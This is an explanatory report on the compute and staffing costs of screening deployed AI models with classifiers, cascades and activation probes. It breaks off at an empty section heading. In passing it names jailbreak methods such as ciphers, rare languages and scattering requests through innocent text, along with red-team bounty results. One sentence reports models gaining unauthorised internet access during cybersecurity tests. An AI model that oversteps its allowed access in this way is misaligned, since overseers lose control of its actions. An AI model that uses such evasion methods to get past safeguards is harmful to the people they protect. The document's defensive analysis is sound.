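# The cost of keeping deployed AI models safe as usage and capability grow

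## What it takes to keep a deployed model safe

Keeping a deployed AI model safe is a continuing job. A model is deployed once its developer opens it to the public, either in a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude or through an interface on which other companies build. Most requests are harmless, but a small share are for things such as working malware, a recipe for a poison, or help planning an attack on a named person. The developer has to find these requests and decide what to do about them, while users and their tricks keep changing. People write rules, judge examples and read the hard cases. AI models do most of the checking, which takes computing power, or compute. The natural unit for counting this work is the exchange, which is one user request together with the model's response.

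### Safety inside the model and safety around it

Developers build part of the protection into the model itself. Before release, they train it to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of good refusals to imitate, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or having another AI grade its answers against a constitution, a written set of principles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters", the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. They add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because it refuses in the same run of computation in which it would otherwise have answered.

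Trained refusals fail often enough that no large developer relies on them alone. An attacker can jailbreak a model, meaning prompt it in a way that gets past its safeguards, by putting the request in cipher, translating it into a language that was scarce in the training data, or splitting it into steps that each look innocent. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train it away, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. Training a model to refuse more can also lead to "over-refusal", in which it becomes so cautious that it turns away people with ordinary medical questions, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). A refusal also leaves the user free to rephrase the request and try again.

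Developers supplement safety training with a layer outside the model: filters on inputs and outputs, records of how accounts behave over time, and staff who review suspicious cases. This layer is a recurring cost because it has to check new traffic every day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists extra compute among the drawbacks of content filters, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that both compute and delay rise with the number of inputs a developer wants to assess. Training costs recur too, since each new model needs safety training and each wave of jailbreaks may require more. But developers pay for training per model version, whereas they pay for the outer layer on every request.

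### One exchange through the loop

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot how much fumigant gas would fill a closed space of sixty cubic metres, and how soon the air would become dangerous to a person inside. The user runs a greenhouse, but nothing in the message shows this.

The developer began handling this question long before it arrived, by writing a policy on what people may use the model for. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company works with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety, who test the model with difficult prompts to find weaknesses in the policy or the model's behaviour. A general rule against helping with chemical attacks still does not settle the greenhouse question. Someone has to turn the rule into guidelines with definitions, borderline cases and cut-offs, so that two people, or a person and a machine,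 reach the same verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, calls this step operationalisation.

The next requirement is labels, which are judgements by a person or an AI that an example does or does not break a policy. Good labels are hard to get. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system, and much of it concerns disagreement over labels. When instructions were imprecise, annotators relied on their own opinions, and their inconsistent labels were harder for the model to learn from. The team therefore held regular calibration sessions on cases where annotators and in-house auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions.

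Random audits are a poor check on annotators because nearly all examples are harmless, so an annotator who marked everything "allowed" would agree with the auditor almost every time. Markov and colleagues stopped auditing at random. For each category of harm, they drew ten examples that annotators had marked as violations, which exposed false alarms, and ten that the current model rated as probable violations, which exposed misses. Many developers also keep a gold set, a small set of examples that experts have labelled with great care, and use it to check other labellers, human or AI. The gold set also needs updating as policies and content change.

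Engineers use the labelled examples to train a safety classifier, a model that scores content or exchanges as allowed or not allowed under a policy. The classifier usually isn't given the policy text. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it infers the line between safe and unsafe content from what the examples marked unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Moving that line adds to costs because some of the old labels become wrong and the classifier has to be trained again. Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling old data is often impractical.

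Palla and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer puts the written policy in a language model's prompt and asks for a verdict on each item. The developer can then change the policy by editing a document. But a larger model must now process the policy for every item it judges, so the added compute offsets some of the saving on labels. The developer also still needs some labels, because the only practical way to check whether the model applies the policy as its writers meant is to compare its verdicts with careful human ones.

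When the greenhouse question comes in, the classifier scores it, and may score the answer as well while the model is still producing it. A score above a chosen threshold raises a flag. How many flags the developer ends up with depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

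share of exchanges flagged = *r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)

When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the false positive rate is also one in a thousand. A million exchanges would then include 1,000 harmful ones, of which a classifier with 90 per cent recall would catch 900. It would also flag 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes, even though it is right about harmless exchanges 99.9 per cent of the time. If harm were ten times rarer, the correct flags would fall to 90, the false ones would stay at about 1,000, and eleven flags in twelve would be mistakes. At such low rates, the number of flags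 reflects the volume of harmless traffic far more than the amount of harm. The developer can reduce the number of flags by raising the threshold, but only by letting more harmful exchanges through.

Someone or something must then triage the flagged cases, sorting them by urgency and deciding who or what examines them. Some responses are automatic. The system can withhold the answer or use what Anthropic calls response steering, which adds instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation so that it answers more carefully. Other cases go to people. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, then dismiss it, send it up for closer study, or find a violation.

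Penalties range from a warning to restricted access to a ban. According to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the choice depends on the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and legal requirements. Companies report a few cases to outside organizations. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Under Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company reports child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, whether it finds the material with a classifier or by hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known images.

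Suppose the system blocks the answer about fumigant, and a reviewer finds two similar questions from the same week and suspends the account. The owner appeals and explains the business. A second reviewer reads further back, finds months of messages about whitefly, and restores access, so one harmless question has taken up two reviewers' time.

The corrected verdict also provides a new label on an example very close to the line between allowed and prohibited content. Classifiers make most of their errors near that line, and ordinary samples contain the fewest examples from there. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar sorting step at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, where experts study prominent items that the automated labeller keeps marking as violations. If the policy turns out to be ambiguous, staff clarify it; if the item is a new kind of threat, it goes to the enforcement team;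 if the labeller was wrong, the item joins the gold set and helps to improve the labeller's instructions. Anthropic's safeguards staff also pass flagged problems to the teams that train the model, who may change what the training rewards.

False alarms tend to come to light because annoyed users complain, but a harmful exchange that the classifier misses prompts no flag, review or appeal, so the developer has to look for it. Markov and colleagues drew new examples for labelling from live traffic, taking some at random, some with high classifier scores, and some on which the classifier was least certain. Users and outsiders also report problems. Anthropic pays rewards for universal jailbreaks and hires contractors to watch forums and black markets for signs of them.

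An unchanged classifier also becomes less accurate over time because of drift, which is change in what users and attackers send. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces drift in online abuse to coded language, new targets and deliberate adaptation to enforcement. It also points out that drift is easy to overlook because overall traffic may look much the same while the classifier misses more and more of one kind of harm. Retraining is therefore routine upkeep, even for a developer that never changes its policy.

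### Three kinds of cost

Some of this spending is fixed. Writing a policy, turning it into guidelines, assembling the first labels and the gold set, and building a classifier cost about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. That cost depends on how many kinds of harm the developer has to cover and how fine the distinctions are.

The work of screening grows with the number of exchanges. Its usual measure is overhead, which is safety compute as a percentage of the compute used by the model being protected. Developers limit overhead with cascades, in which a check that uses little compute covers every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more. They also use activation probes, very small classifiers that read the internal signals a model has already computed while answering. Human review grows with usage too, even though reviewers read only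 a small fraction of the traffic. With the same classifier and the same base rate of harmful exchanges, twice as many exchanges produce twice as many flags, and the Frontier Model Forum calls manual review "inherently slow and difficult to scale".

The remaining costs come from events that make people drop other work, such as a jailbreak spreading on a forum, a user turning out to have planned a real attack, or the developer releasing a new model. New releases are the most predictable. Activation probes generally need retraining for each new version because the signals they read have changed, although the Forum adds that retraining is often quick. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, go further and argue that retraining should be a mandatory part of every model update, since a classifier that reads a model's internal representations can stop working while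 still reporting high confidence. They tested this by adding artificial noise to the representations of small models, and they concede that real updates may shift them differently. The experiment is a good reason to retest such classifiers at each release, but it gives little indication of how badly they would fail.

The total for a year is thus the fixed costs, plus the cost per exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges, plus the cost of responding to that year's events. A developer needs to know which of these terms grow with the number of users, which grow with the model's capability, and which grow with neither, and this isn't obvious from their names. More users bring more exchanges, but they may also bring more people trying to break the safeguards, which would raise event-driven costs too. Greater capability can add to the fixed costs. When Anthropic tested a tool that let Claude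 operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, and built new detection methods before launch. But a more capable model may also be a better and cheaper labeller than the people it replaces. Depending on the combined effect, safety work could take up a shrinking share of a growing developer's budget, or a share that rises with every release.

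## How the costs grow with the number of users

In mid-2025 more than 700 million people a week used ChatGPT and sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) that by November 2026 OpenAI's head of consumer products was putting the weekly figure at 1.2 billion people. At the same number of messages per person, that would be roughly 4.3 billion messages a day. The true number may well be higher, because people use the product more over time. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that users sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A developer has to screen every exchange, so its screening costs can grow faster than its number of users even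 when the cost per exchange stays the same.

### A formula for the yearly cost

Over a year, a developer's spending on safety comes to:

total = fixed cost + *N* × (first-stage screening + share escalated × second-stage cost + share sent to people × cost per review) + updates × (labels + retraining + testing) + incidents × cost per incident

Here *N* is the number of exchanges in the year, and the bracket after it is the average cost of handling one, from the first check of the cascade to the rare human review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar mix of blocklists, hash matching, classifiers, reasoning models and human review. An update is one round of retraining, whether for drift, a new policy or a new model.

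A cascade saves money by sending an exchange to an expensive check only when a cheap one cannot settle it. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared simple statistical classifiers, which run on ordinary processors, with fine-tuned language models, which need specialised chips. The cheaper of the two language models cost 45 times as much per request as the simplest classifier. On familiar kinds of jailbreak, the cheap stage of their cascade could settle 80 per cent of prompts. If the cheap check costs one unit, an average exchange would then cost 1 + 0.2 × 45 = 10 units, compared with 45 if every exchange went to the language model. As long as a fifth of the traffic still reaches the second stage, the saving cannot exceed fivefold, however expensive that stage is.

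Dividing the total by *N* gives the average cost per exchange. If the fixed cost, the updates and the incidents stay the same, they add less to that average as *N* grows, but the handling cost per exchange does not shrink. The average therefore falls towards the handling cost but never below it. The table uses invented figures of $50 million a year for everything outside the bracket and $1 per thousand exchanges for handling.

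| Exchanges a day | Total a year | Average per thousand exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50.4 million | $138 |
| 100 million | $86.5 million | $2.37 |
| 1 billion | $415 million | $1.14 |
| 10 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.01 |

Between the first two rows, use grows a hundredfold but the total yearly cost rises by only 72 per cent. Between the last two, use grows tenfold and the total cost almost ninefold. Growth makes safety much cheaper per exchange for a small developer, but a very large developer's fixed cost per exchange is already small, so it can lower its average cost only by reducing the handling cost.

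### False flags and the number of reviewers

Most of the handling cost can turn out to be reviewers' time, which depends on how many exchanges the classifier flags. As before, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

share flagged = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

The share of uses flagged does not depend on *N*, so the number of flags grows in proportion to use as long as the three rates stay constant. When harm is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so the share is approximately *b* × *r* + *f*. False flags then outnumber true ones when *f* exceeds about *b* × *r*.

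A hypothetical service handles one billion exchanges a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, so it catches 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful exchanges and also flags about 500,000 harmless ones. If every flag takes a person three minutes to review, and each person reviews for six hours a day, the service needs about 4,240 reviewers at work every day, including weekends. With a five-day week, it would have to employ about 5,900, before allowing for holidays. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

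| Case | Flags a day | Flags that are correct | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 509,000 | 1.8% | 4,240 |
| False positive rate of 0.005% | 59,000 | 15% | 490 |
| Recall of 99%, same false positive rate | 509,900 | 1.9% | 4,250 |
| Twice the base rate | 518,000 | 3.5% | 4,320 |
| Twice the exchanges | 1,018,000 | 1.8% | 8,480 |

Doubling the share of harmful exchanges adds about 75 reviewers, while doubling the traffic adds more than 4,000, nearly all of whom would be reviewing false positives. If a reviewer costs $200 a day, review in the starting case costs 85 cents per thousand exchanges, most of the $1 handling cost in the earlier table. The lower false positive rate reduces that to 10 cents. Dobi and colleagues also prioritise reducing false positives at Pinterest, tuning their automated labeller to make as few as possible while keeping recall above a set level.

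A cascade is one way to get a low false positive rate. If the first stage wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless exchanges and the second stage clears 99 per cent of those, 0.05 per cent of harmless exchanges remain flagged. If the second stage clears 99.9 per cent, 0.005 per cent remain. Anthropic says the first stage can therefore flag more exchanges without causing needless refusals, because a flag there leads only to a closer check. But both stages must flag a harmful exchange before anyone acts on it. If each stage catches 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and their errors are unrelated, together they catch only about 90 per cent.

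Test results tend to understate the burden of false flags, because test sets contain far more harm than real traffic does. In Majhi and colleagues' main comparison, 55 per cent of the prompts were malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI models, adjusts for the base rate but sets it at 8 per cent. At that rate, 99.4 per cent of the flags from the invented service's classifier would be correct, compared with 1.8 per cent at a rate of one in 100,000.

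Base rates are hard to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some, though for users in distress and not for misuse. The company estimated that 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05 per cent contained indications of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05 per cent is 1.25 million messages. Spending three minutes on each would take more than 10,000 reviewers, even with no false flags. When a problem is this common, the main safeguard has to be the model's own reply, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to point people towards crisis helplines and other professional help.

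At the other extreme, a capable model screening for a narrow harm can produce very few flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed eleven months of exchanges that its filters had failed to check. The company had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in about 133 million exchanges and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to attack the model, so staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attacks. At that rate of flagging, the invented service would need only 75 reviewers. But Anthropic used compute to get so few flags, by running a large model over every exchange, and the number of flags doesn't show how many harmful exchanges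 the model missed. The users were also hired contractors, who may differ a good deal from the public.

Three minutes per flag could be too little. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest examined their labeller's false positives, most were borderline and few were plainly innocent. Reviewers would need longer for such cases than for obvious mistakes. If false flags in chat traffic are also mostly borderline, a classifier that learns to clear the easy cases will reduce the number of flags by a larger proportion than the hours of review.

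### A constant rate or a constant number of failures

Everything so far assumes that the classifier stays as good as it was. A growing developer also has to decide whether that is good enough. The number of harmful exchanges that get past the classifier is:

misses = *N* × *b* × (1 − *r*)

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of a model's own failures by multiplying the number of queries by the chance of failure on each. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights each model's failure rate on a kind of request by how often people make such requests in practice, because a 1 per cent failure rate produces many more failures on a common kind of request than on a rare one.

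Under a constant-rate target, the developer keeps the share of missed harm where it is. The invented service misses 1,000 of its 10,000 harmful exchanges a day, and at ten times the use it would miss 10,000 of 100,000. Each exchange is as safe as before, and the same classifier will do, so costs grow in line with use. Under a constant-number target, the service may miss 1,000 a day however large it becomes. The miss rate then has to fall as 1/*N*:

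| Exchanges a day | Misses a day at 90% recall | Miss rate that keeps misses at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The developer could lower the miss rate by adding a second classifier and sending an exchange to a reviewer if either one flags it. Suppose each catches 90 per cent of harmful exchanges and their errors are unrelated. Together they would miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, which is the 1 per cent needed at ten billion exchanges a day. But their false flags would add up to about 0.1 per cent of harmless exchanges, and the service would need about 84,000 reviewers, compared with about 42,000 for one classifier. A tenfold rise in use would therefore require a twentyfold rise in reviewers. This estimate is optimistic, because two classifiers trained on similar examples will often miss the same attacks.

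Proving that the target has been met gets harder as well. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one harmful exchange in ten, a developer needs about 30 harmful test examples and no misses. For one in a hundred, the developer needs about 300 examples, and for one in a thousand, about 3,000. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, finding 300 examples in ordinary traffic would mean searching about 30 million exchanges. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that small tests can also miss failures by the model itself that appear only over billions of requests.

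For most harms, it is hard to justify the extra expense of a constant-number target, which holds the expected number of failures steady as use grows. If a chatbot writes an abusive message for one user in a million, ten times as many users means ten times as many abusive messages, but also ten times as much useful work, and each message does limited damage. A catastrophe is different because most of its victims would never have used the service, and having more satisfied users does not reduce the harm to those victims. Suppose a service can expect 0.01 catastrophic failures a year, which is about a 1 per cent chance of at least one. If the failure rate per use stays constant, ten times the use raises that chance to 9.5 per cent and a hundred times the use raises it to 63 per cent. Keeping it at 1 per cent requires a constant-number target.

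The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security made the same argument about air travel in its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997). The American accident rate had been low but flat for two decades, and the commission warned that accidents would multiply with traffic unless the rate fell. Boeing had projected that, at an unchanged global rate, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015. The commission proposed cutting the American fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that the rate fell by about 65 per cent, enough to offset nearly a threefold growth in traffic. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic control, has since adopted the target that the yearly number of fatal accidents to which air traffic management contributes must not rise, "irrespective of traffic growth". Aviation shows that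 a large industry can reduce its failure rate while it expands. But aviation engineers work mainly against malfunctions and human error, whereas safety classifiers have to stop people who study them and adapt.

AI developers seldom state either kind of target. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly tie safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Many also rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. The paper warns that if the baseline keeps shifting, absolute risk can rise unnoticed. Neither approach, as the paper defines it, includes the number of exchanges, so a developer could satisfy both while its expected number of serious failures grew with every new user.

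A constant-number target has a weakness when it applies to each company separately. If a million users move from one developer to another, the total risk to the public may not change, but the developer that gained them has to meet a stricter standard. Ten small developers with one expected failure each are also no safer than one large developer with ten. Logically, the cap should apply to the whole industry, and someone would have to divide it among developers. The cap costs least when it covers only a few kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons, because a developer can run separate classifiers for those and leave the rest of its screening at a constant rate.

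### Why costs may grow more slowly than use

Like the fixed costs, the cost of some routine measurement hardly grows with the number of users. To estimate how common a harm is, a developer labels a random sample of exchanges. The sample size depends on how rare the harm is and how precise the estimate must be, and barely on total traffic. By the formula that Dobi and colleagues use, estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within a fifth of its value takes about 9.6 million randomly chosen exchanges, whether the service handles 100 million a day or 10 billion. They reduce this number by sampling risky-looking items more often and correcting for that in the estimate.

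Repeated cases also cost less than new ones. Hash matching catches every later copy of an image that has already been reviewed. Text is harder to match because a small rewording changes the hash, but many people copy the same jailbreak, and one good label can help a classifier recognise all the copies. If a hundredfold rise in traffic brought only ten times as many distinct kinds of attack, labelling costs would rise roughly tenfold. Screening costs would still rise a hundredfold, because the classifier has to run on every copy.

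### Why costs may grow faster than use

Growth usually takes a service into new languages, file types and products, on which its classifiers have had less training. Suppose the invented service adds a language that makes up 1 per cent of its traffic, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless exchanges in that language instead of 0.05 per cent. That adds about 95,000 false flags a day and raises the review workload by almost a fifth. The developer can lower the rate by training the classifier on labelled examples in the new language, but it may need them for each policy and each product. A service with 20 languages, four file types and five products has 400 combinations to test.

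A larger service may also attract more attackers, since a jailbreak is worth more when it works on a more widely used product. AI also helps attackers. In its September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) describes adversaries who operate faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. More attacks would hardly change the number of reviewers, as the doubled base rate in the table shows, but they would lead to more misses, and therefore more incidents and emergency updates.

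Each incident can also become more expensive, because investigators may have to search everything the company has stored. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet during cybersecurity tests. The search found four, including one from January that the company did not discover until August. If the number of incidents and the size of the record each search must cover both grow in line with use, the cost of searching grows with the square of *N*. Ten times the use would mean a hundred times the searching, unless investigators can narrow down where to look.

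The law can make costs jump suddenly, because some duties apply in full once a service reaches a set number of users. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. This tier applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

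### The weakest assumptions

The false positive rate depends on who uses the service and what they send, as well as on the classifier, but the formula includes only the classifier. The number of reviewers needed is almost proportional to that rate, so a staffing forecast based on last year's users can be badly wrong even if the traffic forecast is right.

It also assumes that the first stage of a cascade passes on the cases it cannot classify reliably. Majhi and colleagues tested this with attacks from sources that were new to their cheap classifiers. The classifiers rated 72 per cent of those attacks as harmless with high confidence, so the costlier stage never received them. Such failures make a cascade look cheaper than it is, because fewer escalations lower the bill and the bill does not show that attacks were missed.

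Some harm shows only across a whole conversation, so safety checks can't always treat each exchange separately. OpenAI has said that signs of risk can be subtle and spread over many messages. A classifier that rereads the conversation after every turn processes one exchange, then two, then three, for a total of 55 over a ten-turn conversation. Reusing earlier computation or keeping short summaries would reduce this work. Without such savings, longer conversations would raise the handling cost even if the number of users stayed the same.

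The least realistic assumption is that a person reads every flag. OpenAI says its staff "may review" flagged content, which leaves the company free to decide how much they read. A developer with 509,000 flags a day and 500 reviewers can let software settle most cases, have staff examine only the most serious, or raise the threshold until there are few enough flags for the staff to handle. Each choice holds the payroll down while use grows. The harm to users whom the software wrongly blocks, and to victims of what it lets through, doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

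## The compute cost of screening every conversation

A classifier has to process every exchange before anyone can tell which ones need attention, so a developer cannot skip this first check, even if it leaves the resulting flags unread. The compute needed for this check fell sharply between early 2025 and late 2026. Anthropic has published a detailed record of how this happened across four successive systems that screen for one kind of misuse, requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

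### A second model beside the first

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of classifiers for screening conversations with Claude. Anthropic trained two language models on synthetic examples written from a constitution. One checked the user's prompt. The other scored the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and could stop it partway through. With the classifiers, Claude refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

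Sharma and colleagues also report that human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused many more harmless requests than the version with the 23.7 per cent overhead. They ran automated tests on the newer version. Anthropic says that people who later took up its challenge to break the classifiers found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

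The overhead follows almost directly from the size of the classifiers. They were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and using Haiku to filter a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds about 25 per cent to the cost of inference. A classifier that processes the same tokens as the main model, using a quarter of the compute per token, adds a quarter to that cost. The developer can lower this overhead by using a cheaper classifier, running the classifier on less of the traffic, or reusing work that the main model has already done. Anthropic went on to do all three.

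### From one large classifier to a cascade

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the two separate checks by scattering a request through innocent text, or by having the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two checks with one exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. At first this raised the compute by 50%, because the new classifier was the size of Haiku and the old output classifier had been smaller.

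The table gives the paper's results for all four systems, with the compute of the previous generation set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

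The third system is a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10 per cent of them to a larger one, which costs about three times as much to run. If the larger classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average exchange costs:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

That is a 2.3-fold reduction in compute compared with running the larger classifier on everything. The table shows a larger fall, from 150 to 27.8, or 5.4-fold, but Anthropic had also moved to a newer classifier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and improved the software that runs it. These changes alone cut compute threefold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the formula predicts. The paper does not explain the gap, which could come from rounding in "one third" and "10 per cent" or from overhead that the formula leaves out.

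The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the remaining 0.43 units of compute, or 77 per cent. Even if it escalated nothing, the average would fall only to 0.33. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Why a probe is nearly free

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. An activation probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score. The main model has already done most of the computation by turning the text into numbers that reflect its meaning.

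Cunningham and colleagues work through the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They take it to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, and the probe does one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier must process the text from scratch. A small one with 4 billion parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 8 billion operations, which is 21,000 times as many as the probe. The 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.0007 per cent to that.

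A probe can be useful despite its simple calculation because the main model's activations, which it takes as input, already contain so much information. In an earlier test at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that the better probes outperformed a separate classifier using about 2 per cent of the main model's compute, but did worse than one using about 9 per cent. Retraining just the last layer of the main model as a classifier worked about as well as a separate classifier using 25 per cent. None of the attackers in that test had been trying to beat a probe, so the results might not hold against attackers who were.

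A probe that scores an answer as it appears must give a score after every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to treat those sentences as harmful would stop many harmless answers. The 2026 team therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored as most suspicious. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the resulting probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built on Haiku 4.5.

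In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5 per cent of them to a Haiku-based classifier. With the probe's cost rounded to zero, the average exchange costs:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units

Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives 7.9, which reproduces the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports over the two-stage cascade.

The probe also improves the final verdict. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the probe's slightly more weight. These scores are less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. This partly addresses the tendency of classifiers trained on similar examples to miss the same attacks.

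### What "40x" compares

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). A threefold saving came from the newer model and better software, so the redesign itself accounts for a factor of about 14. Compared with the previous generation, the total reduction is about 29-fold.

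Anthropic estimates that the system would need roughly 1 per cent additional compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the earlier numbers, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent is 0.8 per cent. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference would pay about $10 million for screening at the new rate, compared with $237 million at the old one.

The 1 per cent overhead depends on how much compute the protected model uses. With 5.5 per cent of traffic escalated, it implies that the second stage uses about 18 per cent as much compute as Opus 4.0. If the protected model needed only a fifth of Opus's compute, the same screening would add about 5 per cent. Anthropic tried the system on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but gives no overhead figure for it. Cascades don't guarantee a low overhead. OpenAI also uses a fast topic classifier to decide which exchanges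 need a slower check, yet it reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16 per cent of compute in some launches.

### Attacks and refusals

To test the final system, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to find one method that would get a guarded model to answer eight questions about weapons in detail. An AI grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's answer. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such attack, which took 30 hours to develop, and none that worked on all eight questions.

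Testers found one vulnerability in the new system in 198,000 attempts, which is very little to base a rate on. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and testers would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The same calculation for the two-stage cascade, which had five in 569,000, gives about 48 per cent. The test therefore makes it unlikely that the new system is much weaker than the other two, which use more compute, but it can't show that it is stronger. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic changed the rewards, four of the eight questions, and the models being protected.

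Failing to find a universal jailbreak also does not prove that none exists. Testers in the reward programme did not find one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic measured refusals by running the final system in the background on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the 0.38 per cent in the first paper, but Anthropic's reconstruction of the previous generation refused only 0.073 per cent, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The two systems in between refused fewer requests than the final one, so the last eightfold reduction in compute seems to have come with a small rise in refusals, although the measurements come from different periods.

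At the hypothetical service, the same false-flag rate of 0.05 per cent kept thousands of reviewers busy. Anthropic's system stops the answer without needing a reviewer, so its false flags instead affect users who asked legitimate questions.

### Google's probes for Gemini

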